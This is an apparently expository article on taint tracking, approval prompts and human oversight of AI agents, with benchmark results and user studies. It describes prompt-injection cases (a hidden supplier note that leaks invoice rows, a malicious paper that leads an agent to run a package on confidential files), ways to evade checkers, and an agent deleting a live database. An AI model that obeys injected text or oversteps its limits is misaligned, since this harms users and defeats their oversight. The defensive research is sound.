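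The checker sometimes misses a secret that the agent has paraphrased. It can also block a harmless message that mentions a private record without revealing its contents, so it might well stop Alex's agent from telling Marco that the figures aren't public yet. Shim and colleagues expect that an attacker could split one secret across several messages that each look harmless, like the digits of the card number. They didn't test prompt injection, where an attacker might plant text in a message to mislead the checker.

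### Code, a model or a person?

Fixed code gives the same answer however persuasive the text is and however many requests it has already checked. But it covers too few cases, as SA-CUA's results without an attacker show. Seip and colleagues accept such restrictions for the sake of safety. Designers can also add rules and trusted sources, but they have to decide on each one before seeing the cases it will apply to.

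A model can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but an attacker may be able to influence the text it judges. Shim and colleagues argue that isolating the checker and limiting its answer to one word leaves little room for manipulation, and their low leak rates support this for the attacks they tried. Seip and colleagues reject using a model as judge, but they are concerned with endorsement, where an attacker may have written all of the text being judged. FlowSeal's checker has a more reliable basis for its judgement because it compares a message with records that the owner supplied. A model is therefore better suited to spotting leaked secrets than to deciding whether a stranger's email deserves trust.

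People tire, and they often miss harmful requests even when they are fresh. Prudentia and FlowSeal are both designed to ask them less often. But some of these decisions still need a person because they aren't questions of fact. No checker, however accurate, can work out whether Marco should see the sales figures, because that is up to whoever is responsible for them.

The person who should decide may not be the one using the agent. Alex would get the approval request, but the figures came from Priya. In the ownership systems that Sabelfeld and Sands describe, only the owner named in the label can release the data, and FlowSeal also sends the request to the owner. This puts the decision with the right person, but the agent has to wait for someone who may be busy or never answer.

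Code and models can settle many cases without asking a person, but the remaining cases are often hard for people too. A user who wants a laptop may have no better evidence about it than the seller's description, which is all the agent had. The user can still decide the purchase is worth the risk, because it is their money.

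## How is the cost of taint overpropagation measured?

Researchers usually count the approval requests an agent needs to complete a set of benchmark tasks. This count doesn't separate necessary requests from those that overpropagation causes, and researchers who rely on it assume that the approver never makes a mistake. No published study appears to have measured both the spread of taint labels and approvers' errors in the same experiment.

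### Why task completion misleads

Early studies of agents with label checks mostly reported the share of tasks completed. Kolluri and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because the protected agent had no human to approve actions that failed a check, while the unprotected agent could act as if someone had approved everything in advance. By this measure, label checks lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

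Their own results with OpenAI's o3-mini show how misleading this can be. Without human help, an agent with basic labels completed 35.5% of the tasks, 27 percentage points less than an unprotected agent, which completed 62.5%. But many real products ask for approval before every consequential action. An agent of that kind completed only 24.3% when nobody answered, 11 points less than the agent with labels. When somebody approved everything, the agent with labels and the agent that always asks both completed 62.5%.

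### HITL load and TCR@k

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that take human help into account. Let vᵢ be the number of times the agent needs a person to step in during task i. The *HITL load* (for "human in the loop") adds these up over the tasks that the agent completes:

HITL load = Σ vᵢ, over completed tasks only

*TCR@k* is the share of all n tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions each:

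TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) ÷ n

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes four, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 interventions, and fails the fifth. The load is 4. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 60% and TCR@3 is 80%. More approvals cannot raise the rate above 80%, a ceiling called TCR@∞.

The load can also be worked out from the completion rates:

HITL load = n × [(TCR@∞ − TCR@0) + (TCR@∞ − TCR@1) + (TCR@∞ − TCR@2) + …]

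In the example, the load is 5 × (40% + 20% + 20%) = 4. An agent can reduce its load by completing more tasks without help or by completing fewer tasks overall. If the agent in the example failed the task that needs three interventions, its load would fall from 4 to 1, but the user would be worse off. A low load is therefore hard to interpret without the completion rate.

### Planning around the policy

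Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to compare four agents. The first asks for approval before every consequential action, and the second asks only when a basic label check fails. The third, FIDES, hides untrusted data in variables, and the fourth, Prudentia, adds planning to FIDES.

The main model in FIDES has no information about which policies apply to its tools, so it may open a variable for convenience and make every later action require approval. Prudentia gives its model the label on its own context, tool descriptions that state which policy each tool has to satisfy, and instructions with worked examples of what opening a variable leads to. The model can use this information in the planning step before it opens a variable. If it opens one without an endorsement, the program opens all the others too, because the context is already tainted and hiding them would no longer reduce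 the number of approvals.

The label checks are the same as in FIDES, so a bad plan leads to extra requests or a failed task rather than a successful attack.

In one run, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Prudentia's plan included no consequential actions, so it opened the calendar entries and the email without asking for an endorsement and finished with no interventions. The search had also found an email from an aol.com address with a similar name. If the agent had shown the user a link from that email, the policy would have allowed it, because showing text to the user doesn't count as a consequential action. The user may therefore still have something to check when the load is zero.

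### Results on AgentDojo

The table gives averages over repeated runs of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with five repetitions in the main experiments. "Completed" is TCR@∞, the share of tasks completed with unlimited approvals.

| Model and measure | Always ask | Basic labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: HITL load | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o: TCR@0 | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
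| GPT-4o: completed | 72.2% | 72.2% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini: HITL load | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o3-mini: TCR@0 | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o3-mini: completed | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini: HITL load | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| o4-mini: TCR@0 | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| o4-mini: completed | 70.1% | 70.1% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5: HITL load | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |
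| GPT-5: TCR@0 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5: completed | 72.3% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

The first two agents necessarily have identical completion rates with every model, because they differ only in which actions need approval and the scoring assumes that every request is granted.

With o3-mini, the load falls at each step. The last drop is smaller than the variation between runs, but Prudentia also completed more tasks than FIDES. With o4-mini, Prudentia's load was about half that of FIDES (19.2 vs. 36.8), but its completion rate was 2.5 points lower.

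With o4-mini and GPT-5, FIDES completed many more tasks without help than basic labels did, but it didn't reduce the load. With o4-mini, about 22 of the tasks FIDES completed needed help, compared with 27 for basic labels, but each of those tasks needed 1.7 requests on average instead of 1.3. Hiding data let some tasks finish without any requests, but the extra requests on the tasks that still needed help offset that reduction.

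Planning helped most with GPT-5, run at a high reasoning setting. Prudentia's load was less than a fifth of FIDES's, and it completed 15.6 percentage points more tasks without help. With GPT-4o, Prudentia had three times FIDES's load and completed fewer tasks without help. Kolluri and colleagues say that reasoning models handle hidden variables better, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. FIDES's low load with GPT-4o is also partly due to failed tasks, because FIDES completed 16 percentage points fewer tasks than the agents that hide nothing.

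Prudentia also needs more computation. With GPT-4o, Kolluri and colleagues estimate an average cost of 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, depending on task type, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 0.4 to 1.1 cents for basic labels. They hadn't yet tried to reduce these costs.

### Zero requests on WASP

On WASP, the benchmark with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia had a load of zero with all four models tested, while the agent that always asks averaged 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks in every comparison, because hidden instructions in posts often confused the other agent.

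The zero result is less impressive than it sounds because WASP pairs its 21 attacks with only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Neither requires the agent to read what other users have written, so an agent can hide all of that text and still complete both tasks. FIDES did about as well without any policy-aware planning. The result doesn't show how many requests would remain when an agent does need to read other users' text.

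AgentDojo is a harder test, but it also contains little of the repetition that makes overpropagation burdensome. With o3-mini and basic labels, 35.5% of tasks needed no approval and another 23.3% needed exactly one. Only about 4% were completed with more than one approval. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests partly because its tasks tend to end soon after the agent reads something, leaving few later actions for taint to affect.

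They used longer office scenarios instead. Their agent, using GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 88% of these, but only 56.5% when it could no longer send a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted data. Lasting taint can therefore reduce how many longer tasks an agent completes. They measured completed tasks and successful attacks, but not how often a person had to step in.

### Newer measurements

Kolluri and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Kim and colleagues published more recent counts in November 2026, using GPT-6.2 Sol. They used 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar, and the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark, and ran each task three times.

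They compared Flowsh, their command line for agents, with three *sandboxes*, which are fixed limits on the files and websites an agent can use. They also tested a simple label tracker that treated every command's output as untrusted and secret. Each design had to request approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe. A simulated approver refused actions that an attack had influenced and granted the rest.

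| Design | Office tasks completed | Requests per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96% | 6.7 | 78% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76% | 5.7 | 64% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Simple labels | 61% | 1.8 | 68% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88% | 1.2 | 68% | 0.4 |

The strict sandbox is an extreme case of a low approval load caused by task failure. It produced no approval requests and completed five of 267 Terminal-Bench runs.

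The comparison between simple labels and Flowsh comes closest to measuring overpropagation. Both completed 181 Terminal-Bench runs, but simple labels needed 1,707 requests and Flowsh needed 78. Flowsh labels each command according to the files and websites it actually uses, so roughly 95% of the requests with simple labels came from coarse labelling. The test favours precise labels because the task files started out trusted and public.

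The gap was smaller on the office tasks, which involved more sensitive data. All of Flowsh's requests in completed tasks came from tasks that needed both untrusted and confidential data, and those tasks averaged 2.5 requests each. Simple labels completed only 31 of the 51 office runs, compared with 45 for Flowsh, so the 1.8 doesn't include requests from many of their harder runs.

Kim and colleagues also ran every task with no approver, so that every request was refused. This test differs slightly from TCR@0, which Kolluri and colleagues calculate from runs in which the agent gets every approval it asks for. TCR@0 therefore doesn't count tasks the agent might have completed another way after a refusal. When Flowsh had an approver, it completed 57% of Terminal-Bench runs without making a request. It completed 62% when every request was refused. The difference may be chance, but it may also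 mean that agents sometimes find another way to complete a task after a refusal.

### What a count of requests leaves out

HITL load is the same whether or not the user answers the requests correctly. If 48 requests include one harmful action that the user approves, the load is still 48. Kolluri and colleagues count requests in runs without attacks and assume that a person would stop any harmful action. Kim and colleagues ran attacks, and in 39 of the 45 runs where the attack reached the model, Flowsh's first request was about the attack, so the user would see it before any harmless requests had worn down their attention. But they simulated the approver, and they say that nobody has yet verified whether Flowsh's information helps real users decide.

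Leaving out failed tasks also understates the burden. Kolluri and colleagues exclude them because a user would probably refuse some of the requests and give up once the agent stopped making progress. But in most of their failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that failed the policy check, and a user would have to answer at least some of the resulting requests before giving up.

Both measures also reset with each task, although a person's fatigue carries over from one task to the next. An agent that needs one approval per task has an excellent TCR@1, but someone who gives it 60 tasks a day has to answer 60 requests. For studying fatigue, the number of requests per person per day would be more useful than the number per task.

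Finally, the load counts the unnecessary request about the baking reminder the same as the justified one about the lamington ingredients. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, separates the two by counting the questions that the situation didn't require, which it calls *burden*, and measuring the share of required questions that the agent asked.

The benchmark's simple reference agents show why both success rate and user burden matter. An agent that asked exactly the required questions succeeded every time with no burden. One that always asked also succeeded every time but asked the user 2.12 unnecessary questions per episode, and one that never asked succeeded only 51% of the time. The same method would work for taint if researchers marked which actions the restricted data had influenced, as Zhong and colleagues did by hand for their 37 privacy cases.

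### Some requests are more tiring than others

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose charging more for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. Their cost for a conversation is

cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

where the sum runs over the agent's questions. A language model scores how easy each question is to read (r, from 0 to 20) and how valuable the answer is likely to be (v, from 0 to 10). A question scores high on value only if the agent needs the answer, can't find it in the conversation or with its tools, and can get it from the user. Each question therefore costs between 1 and 3.

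Suppose the requests about the ingredients and the reminder are equally readable, with r = 16. The user hasn't seen the shopping list, so the ingredients request might have a value of 8 and a cost of 1.4. The user has already asked for the reminder, so the reminder request might have a value of 1 and a cost of 2.1. This scale therefore gives overpropagation a higher cost than a plain count of requests would.

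To test the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher cost more tiring in 75% of their answers. The value score alone matched their judgments nearly as often (73.6%), while the readability score alone did little better than chance.

The annotators read simulated conversations and didn't have to answer the questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues also designed the measure for optional questions and exempted mandatory confirmations, so applying it to approval requests is an untested extension.

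### Measuring the reviewer's attention

None of these measures shows whether people are still checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, suggest several signs that an organisation could track:

- **Review time.** Reviewers may be losing attention if they take less time while approving just as often, or if they spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones.
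- **Disagreement.** Refusals may become rarer during a session or as the work gets harder.
- **Requests for more information.** A careful reviewer should ask for more when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues argue that one who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing.
- **Planted errors.** Known mistakes in the agent's work can test the reviewer, as Reid and colleagues also suggest. Missed ones could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

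The first three measures are indirect. As with Yu and colleagues' code reviewers, they can also change because people learn from experience or the agent improves.

Planting errors measures the catch rate directly, but each reviewer has to see many of them. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors, it takes about 92 planted errors to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. If one request in 100 contains a planted error, the reviewer has to answer about 9,200 requests first. Planting errors more often would give a quicker answer but could inflate the catch rate. An organisation could combine results from many reviewers, but it would then learn little about any one of them.

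Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers might then act to score well on the measure. For example, someone who knows the company tracks review time can leave a request open for ten seconds without reading it.

### An experiment that would measure both

Researchers could measure label spread and human error together by replaying the same recorded session to different people. Suppose an agent works through a busy inbox and takes 200 consequential actions. The researchers mark by hand the 20 that really depend on untrusted data. Two of these are harmful actions that an injected instruction caused, one early in the session and one late. They then assign participants at random to three groups:

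- With precise labels, participants answer requests about only the 20 marked actions.
- With whole-context labels, they answer requests about 160 actions, including the same 20.
- The third group answers the same 160 requests but takes a break after every 40.

Comparing the first two groups would show how many requests overpropagation adds (140 here) and how they affect the catch rate. Both harmful actions trigger a request in every group, so any difference in the harm stopped would come from people's decisions, not coverage. The third group would help separate the effect of tiredness from that of the rarity of harmful requests, since a break can relieve only tiredness.

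The researchers would also need to record how often people refuse harmless actions, because someone who refuses everything catches every attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* scored decisions on both attacks and harmless actions, but its participants made only 12 decisions each. Recording review time and requests for more information would show whether those indirect signs track the catch rate.

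The experiment would need only about 160 harmful requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if people caught 45% of them with precise labels and 30% with whole-context labels. At two harmful requests per person, each group would need 80 people, or somewhat more because one person's two answers are likely to be similar. A person spending eight seconds on each request would finish 160 requests in about 21 minutes, so a realistic test of fatigue would probably need several sessions over several days. Participants would also need a reason to want the agent to finish, such as a bonus for completed work, or they would have little to lose by refusing.

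## Does a better approval prompt help people catch harmful actions?

A better approval prompt probably does help, at least over a short session. In an experiment that compared four kinds of prompt, people who could see where an agent's data had come from approved fewer than half as many harmful requests as people with an ordinary prompt. They also took twice as long over each decision, so prompts like these are practical only if the agent asks rarely.

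### A request that looks harmless

Hossain and colleagues open *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with an example. A user wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send a report to an outside auditor, who may see only the totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, the file name looks ordinary, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the private rows.

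Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the action to earlier steps. A *local* violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

The things people usually check would not reveal the problem with report.csv. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% of respondents said they checked the file named in a request, and 25% focused on the command or title. Two thirds were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, but sending the auditor a report is what the user asked for.

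A taint tracker could supply the missing information if it has followed the rows into the file. A joined label isn't enough, though. The label {Alex} shows that only Alex may read a text, but not whose email shortened the list. The tracker also has to keep each file's ancestry, meaning the sources that went into it. For a new file z made from inputs z₁ to zₖ, Hossain and colleagues use the rule

ancestry(z) ⊇ ancestry(z₁) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(zₖ)

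The new file inherits the sources of every input, even if the agent copied nothing from that input. This is as cautious as the join, but it keeps the names of the sources.

### Four versions of the prompt

Hossain and colleagues designed an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
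- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, as logged by a recorder that the agent can't alter. If any of these change after the review, check again.
- State the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it.
- Link each statement to the recorded events behind it, and show where evidence is missing.

In the invoice example, a sentence above the buttons states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would be sent to the approved auditor. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the sentence with the quoted restriction and decide whether it is one.

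The experiment involved 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each interface. Each person answered 12 requests, half of them harmful, about email, cloud documents and purchasing. One group saw only a short description of each action. Another also saw the exact details of the tool call. A third saw those details, the user's restriction and a complete log of the agent's steps in time order. The fourth group used the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but arranged them by the four principles.

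| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The rate of harmful approvals was 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the short description, and adding information accounted for 22.5 of those points. This supports the explanation that people approve some harmful requests because the prompt doesn't give them enough information to judge the request. It can't be the whole explanation, since people with all the facts still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

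The benefit of arranging the facts better is less certain. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may be no better than the log at preventing harmful approvals. It seemed to save about five seconds per decision, although the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

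The ledger showed no advantage for violations that depended on several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step account. An attacker who knew this could have the agent copy the data several times before sending it.

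### The cost of an informed decision

At the median speed, reviewing 100 requests takes about 55 minutes with the ledger and 27 minutes with the short description. In the earlier example, reviewing the narrow gate's 20 requests with the ledger would take 11 minutes, and reviewing the wide gate's 800 would take more than seven hours.

When people don't have enough time, they can catch fewer harmful requests with the better prompt. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in an hour, and its user approves whatever they can't get to. With the ledger, the user reviews about 108 requests and catches 76% of the harmful ones among them, or 41% of all the harmful requests. With the short description, the user reviews all 200 and catches 45%. The ledger does better only below about 180 requests an hour. This calculation assumes that people stay as accurate as they were in the experiment, which is unlikely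 with either prompt at that rate.

People shown the ledger also refused more harmless requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3% for people shown the short description. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would matter a great deal for an agent with overpropagated taint. If two of the wide gate's 800 requests are harmful, people using the ledger would catch 0.6 more of them on average, but would also refuse about 47 more harmless actions. If the same two are among the narrow gate's 20 requests, they would refuse only about one more harmless action for the same gain. In practice, people who seldom see a harmful request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

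Workload was much higher with the ledger than with the short description, and about the same as with the log. Arranging the evidence may save people some work in piecing events together, but they still have to read it.

### Showing who would gain access

Microsoft's sample policy for workplace chat produces a prompt that takes much less reading. Before an agent posts a message, the policy looks up the members of the channel and removes everyone who may already read the message's contents. The people left over are those who would newly gain access:

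channel members − permitted readers = people who would gain access

Suppose the channel contains Alex, Priya and Marco, and the message draws on an email that only Alex and Priya may read. The result is {Marco}, the only member who may not read the email. If the context is also untrusted, the agent asks Alex for approval, and the prompt identifies Marco.

Alex can probably answer that quickly, because the prompt narrows the decision to one person. But the prompt doesn't show what Marco would learn or where the information came from, so Alex still has to look at the message. The sample code also lists account IDs instead of names, which would be of little use to most people. Microsoft suggests that prompts could also highlight where untrusted data came from, but doesn't report testing either idea with users.

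Flowsh's prompts show the effects of a command, such as the protected files it would change. In the example that Kim and colleagues give, a malicious research paper persuades an agent to install a software package and run it on a confidential design document. A prompt that shows only the command looks like a routine installation. Flowsh's prompt warns that the command could leak confidential information and overwrite protected files. (*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar report of a command's effects, written for a model that does the approving.)

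A Flowsh user must accept or reject all of a command's file changes together, even if only one breaks the policy. Kim and colleagues chose this because keeping only some of the changes can leave files inconsistent with one another. The user makes fewer decisions, but rejecting one suspicious change also discards the command's useful work, which gives the user a reason to approve.

### When the summary is wrong

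A prompt that explains an action's consequences gives people an explanation to trust. Every statement in the ledger experiment was correct, so the results don't show what happens when a statement is wrong or missing.

Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind the ledger separately. It identified 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. It found 69 of 80 cumulative violations when the record was complete, but 51 when parts of the record were missing.

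These errors could cancel out the ledger's advantage over the log. If people catch 76% of the harmful actions the software identifies and approve all the others, they catch 68% overall, about the same as people who used the log. The true figure is probably higher, since some people would notice a problem without help, but it could be lower if a reassuring summary discourages them from looking.

Some evidence suggests that a better prompt can give false reassurance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They compared a standard record of the agent's steps with a new interface that listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and linked the marks to evidence. The marks followed the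 agent's own reasoning, so the interface showed a green check mark even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement.

Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the standard one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the standard one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the check marks may have contributed. The ledger avoids part of this problem because it contains no verdict and doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own work, though it still relies on the tracker's account.

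Links to evidence protect only the people who follow them, and whether people do depends on how much work it takes. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had manipulated. Participants noticed a risk 8.6% of the time with a fixed on-screen disclaimer and 25% of the time with an alert that interrupted them. The alert helped most where checking was easy. The share who noticed rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the warnings, apparently because they took them as a sign that the system was well protected.

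### When the tracker overstates ancestry

Overpropagation can make prompts misleading as well as more frequent. Flowsh's tracking, which is much finer than a single context label, still overstates what influenced a file in three ways. It counts a file as read if a command merely opens it. It treats every input to a command as influencing every output. And it ignores the order of events within a command, so a file opened at the end affects the labels of files written earlier.

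Suppose a single command saves a meeting agenda and then opens a salary spreadsheet. The agenda inherits the spreadsheet's restrictions. A prompt based on these inherited restrictions would warn that sending the agenda could reveal salaries, and someone who believed the warning would refuse a harmless action.

A tracker that counts the whole context as an input would do worse. If Alex's agent asks for approval to tell Marco only that the sales figures aren't public yet, the prompt would still label the message as drawing on Priya's figures, and a list of people who would gain access would still include Marco. After a few such warnings, Alex would have good reason to stop believing them.

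An accurate list of a report's sources can still leave unclear whether the report is permitted. The auditor may receive summary totals but not the raw invoice rows, and the agent has to add up those rows to produce the totals. A permitted report that totals the rows and a forbidden one that copies them can therefore have the same sources, and a prompt that listed only the sources would raise the same concern about both. The ledger's software is meant to check how the agent produced a file, and the event history lets the reviewer check too.

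### Does the benefit survive repetition?

Twelve decisions are too few to show whether people would keep reading the ledger after hundreds of requests. Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, so participants often had reason to look closely. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

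The ledger's statement of consequences changes with each request, but its layout and the quoted restriction stay the same throughout a task, so people may still become habituated to it. Skimming would also reduce the ledger's effectiveness more than an ordinary prompt's, because its advantage comes from text people have to read. Someone who read only the summary, without opening the evidence, would decide faster but would no longer notice the tracker's mistakes.

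## What can replace approval of each action?

Designers can limit what an agent can access, let the user decide once instead of every time, or have software decide for the user. Each approach reduces the number of approval requests but lets through a different kind of harm.

| Substitute | Requests it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Those for actions inside fixed limits | The limits are too wide, or the task needs something outside them |
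| Standing rule | Repeats of a kind of action the user has allowed | The rule covers actions the user never considered |
| Approval of a whole plan | Those for the separate steps | Some steps depend on data that nobody has read yet |
| Stored permission | Repeats of a disclosure the user has allowed | The old decision no longer fits |
| Predicted permission | Those that resemble past decisions | The guess is wrong, or copies an earlier mistake |
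| Second model | Nearly all | The model misjudges what the user wanted |

### What products used in April 2026

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Sixteen let users set limits such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written policies. None used trust labels, although eight of the research papers in the survey proposed them, and none used a model to check each action against the user's request.

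They think labels haven't caught on because people don't naturally think about where data came from. That is a good objection to labels that users assign by hand, but it applies less to FIDES, where software assigns the labels and the user sees only the resulting requests. The zero for model checks is harder to accept, because Claude Code had an optional automated reviewer by then.

### Limits set in advance

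A sandbox makes many approvals unnecessary because mistakes inside it do little damage. GitHub describes a coding environment that is discarded after each session and a firewall, on by default for its cloud agent, that blocks connections to unauthorised hosts. But sandboxes need upkeep. Anthropic notes that every new capability must be configured and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Looser limits avoid this work but protect less. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to sandbox settings that let the agent write to live systems during a development task.

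Sandboxes also suit some jobs better than others. A coding agent can do most of its work on temporary files, but Alex's agent has to send emails, which take effect outside any sandbox.

Standing rules, such as "always allow this command", work anywhere, but they tend to accumulate, and Wang and colleagues found no principled mechanism for narrowing them again. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether those are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so either about half or about a quarter of users had given almost unlimited permission. In Yan's simulated day, people who set their own rules also blocked less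 overreach than people who decided on each action.

Some products also accept rules in plain language, such as "never touch the live database". The agent's own model interprets these rules, so an injection that misleads the model can also defeat them. Formal rules don't have this weakness, but few users can write them. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a model wrote the rules and missed nearly 30% of those needed.

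Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single prompts, though not necessarily for safety reasons. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, which a single prompt doesn't. But it protects the user only if its steps are specific and software holds the agent to them. Suppose Alex's agent proposes to open the caterer's email and follow any instructions in it. By approving that plan, Alex would be approving the instructions without having read them.

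### Label checks from Microsoft and GitHub

Soon after the period the survey covers, Microsoft and GitHub released experimental support for labels. GitHub's tool server marks the contents of public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as private and trusted. Trusting private repositories can cause undertainting, because a stranger's bug report counts as trusted once an employee copies it into a private repository. The package that defines the labels, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), contains no code to enforce them.

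The checks happen in the program that runs the agent. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has an optional setting that checks the context label before the agent calls certain GitHub tools. When Microsoft described the setting in June 2026, it didn't yet cover every tool or support other servers. For those servers, Microsoft published a gateway that adds labels, but somebody has to write a labelling function and choose or write a policy for each tool.

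Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents, includes a version of FIDES. According to Microsoft, developers can set it to block a call that fails a label check, ask a person about it, or let it through. The last option is for dry runs, where a developer reads the log to find out what the checks would have stopped. That would be an easy way to count unnecessary requests before any user has to answer them.

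Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the feature in May, also describes its limitations. Taint lasts for the rest of a run unless someone explicitly drops the untrusted content. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages, or that weaken when the agent condenses its context. Weakening the labels would need some justification, since a summary can also carry an attacker's influence. Approval prompts name the tool and the label that triggered them, but don't let the user explore how the label arose.

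The announcement also warned that a tool without a label counted as trusted and public. The documentation gives a safer default of untrusted and public, which deals with forgotten integrity labels. But if a developer forgets to label a tool that returns secrets, the confidentiality check still treats the secrets as public.

The code is currently hard to get. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two malicious versions of the Python package stole login credentials for Microsoft's and GitHub's cloud services. Microsoft (2026) said in a notice on 25 November that someone had uploaded them without authorisation on 17 November. The versions are gone from the public package index, but Microsoft was keeping the project's repository offline and had no date for restoring it. The malicious code ran as soon as Python started, so label checks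 on the agent's tool calls couldn't have stopped it.

### Storing the user's decisions

GAAP asks the user to specify who may receive which private data, stores the answers and uses labels to enforce them. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of a user who asks an agent to check in for a flight.

1. The model writes a plan that refers to private data by name, such as "passport number". GAAP keeps the values in a separate store, and the model can't see them without the user's permission.
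2. As the plan runs, GAAP labels each value with its name and passes the label on to anything derived from it.
3. Before a call to an outside service, GAAP works out who would receive which data and looks for a stored decision on each pair, here the airline and the passport number.
4. If there is none, it asks the user. It stores the answer for next time, unless the user allows the disclosure just once.
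5. It logs what the airline received. If the airline later returns a booking confirmation, GAAP labels it with that data, because the confirmation may repeat it.

The last step catches indirect leaks. If the agent tries to email the confirmation to a friend, GAAP checks whether the friend may have the passport number. It does this even if the confirmation doesn't contain the number. Developers can reduce this overlabeling by specifying what each tool can return, for instance that a food-ordering service repeats the order but never the password. Without such notes, GAAP labels a service's results as possibly containing everything the service has ever received, so taint could build up over years of use.

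In Stanley and colleagues' test of 100 tasks, storing decisions reduced the average number of requests from 3.8 to 1.5 per task, and in one early task from 57 to 7. However, 80 of the tasks were variations on the other 20, so the same data kept going to the same recipients. Storing decisions would probably save fewer requests in more varied work. New users also get most of the requests at the start, when they know least about the agent.

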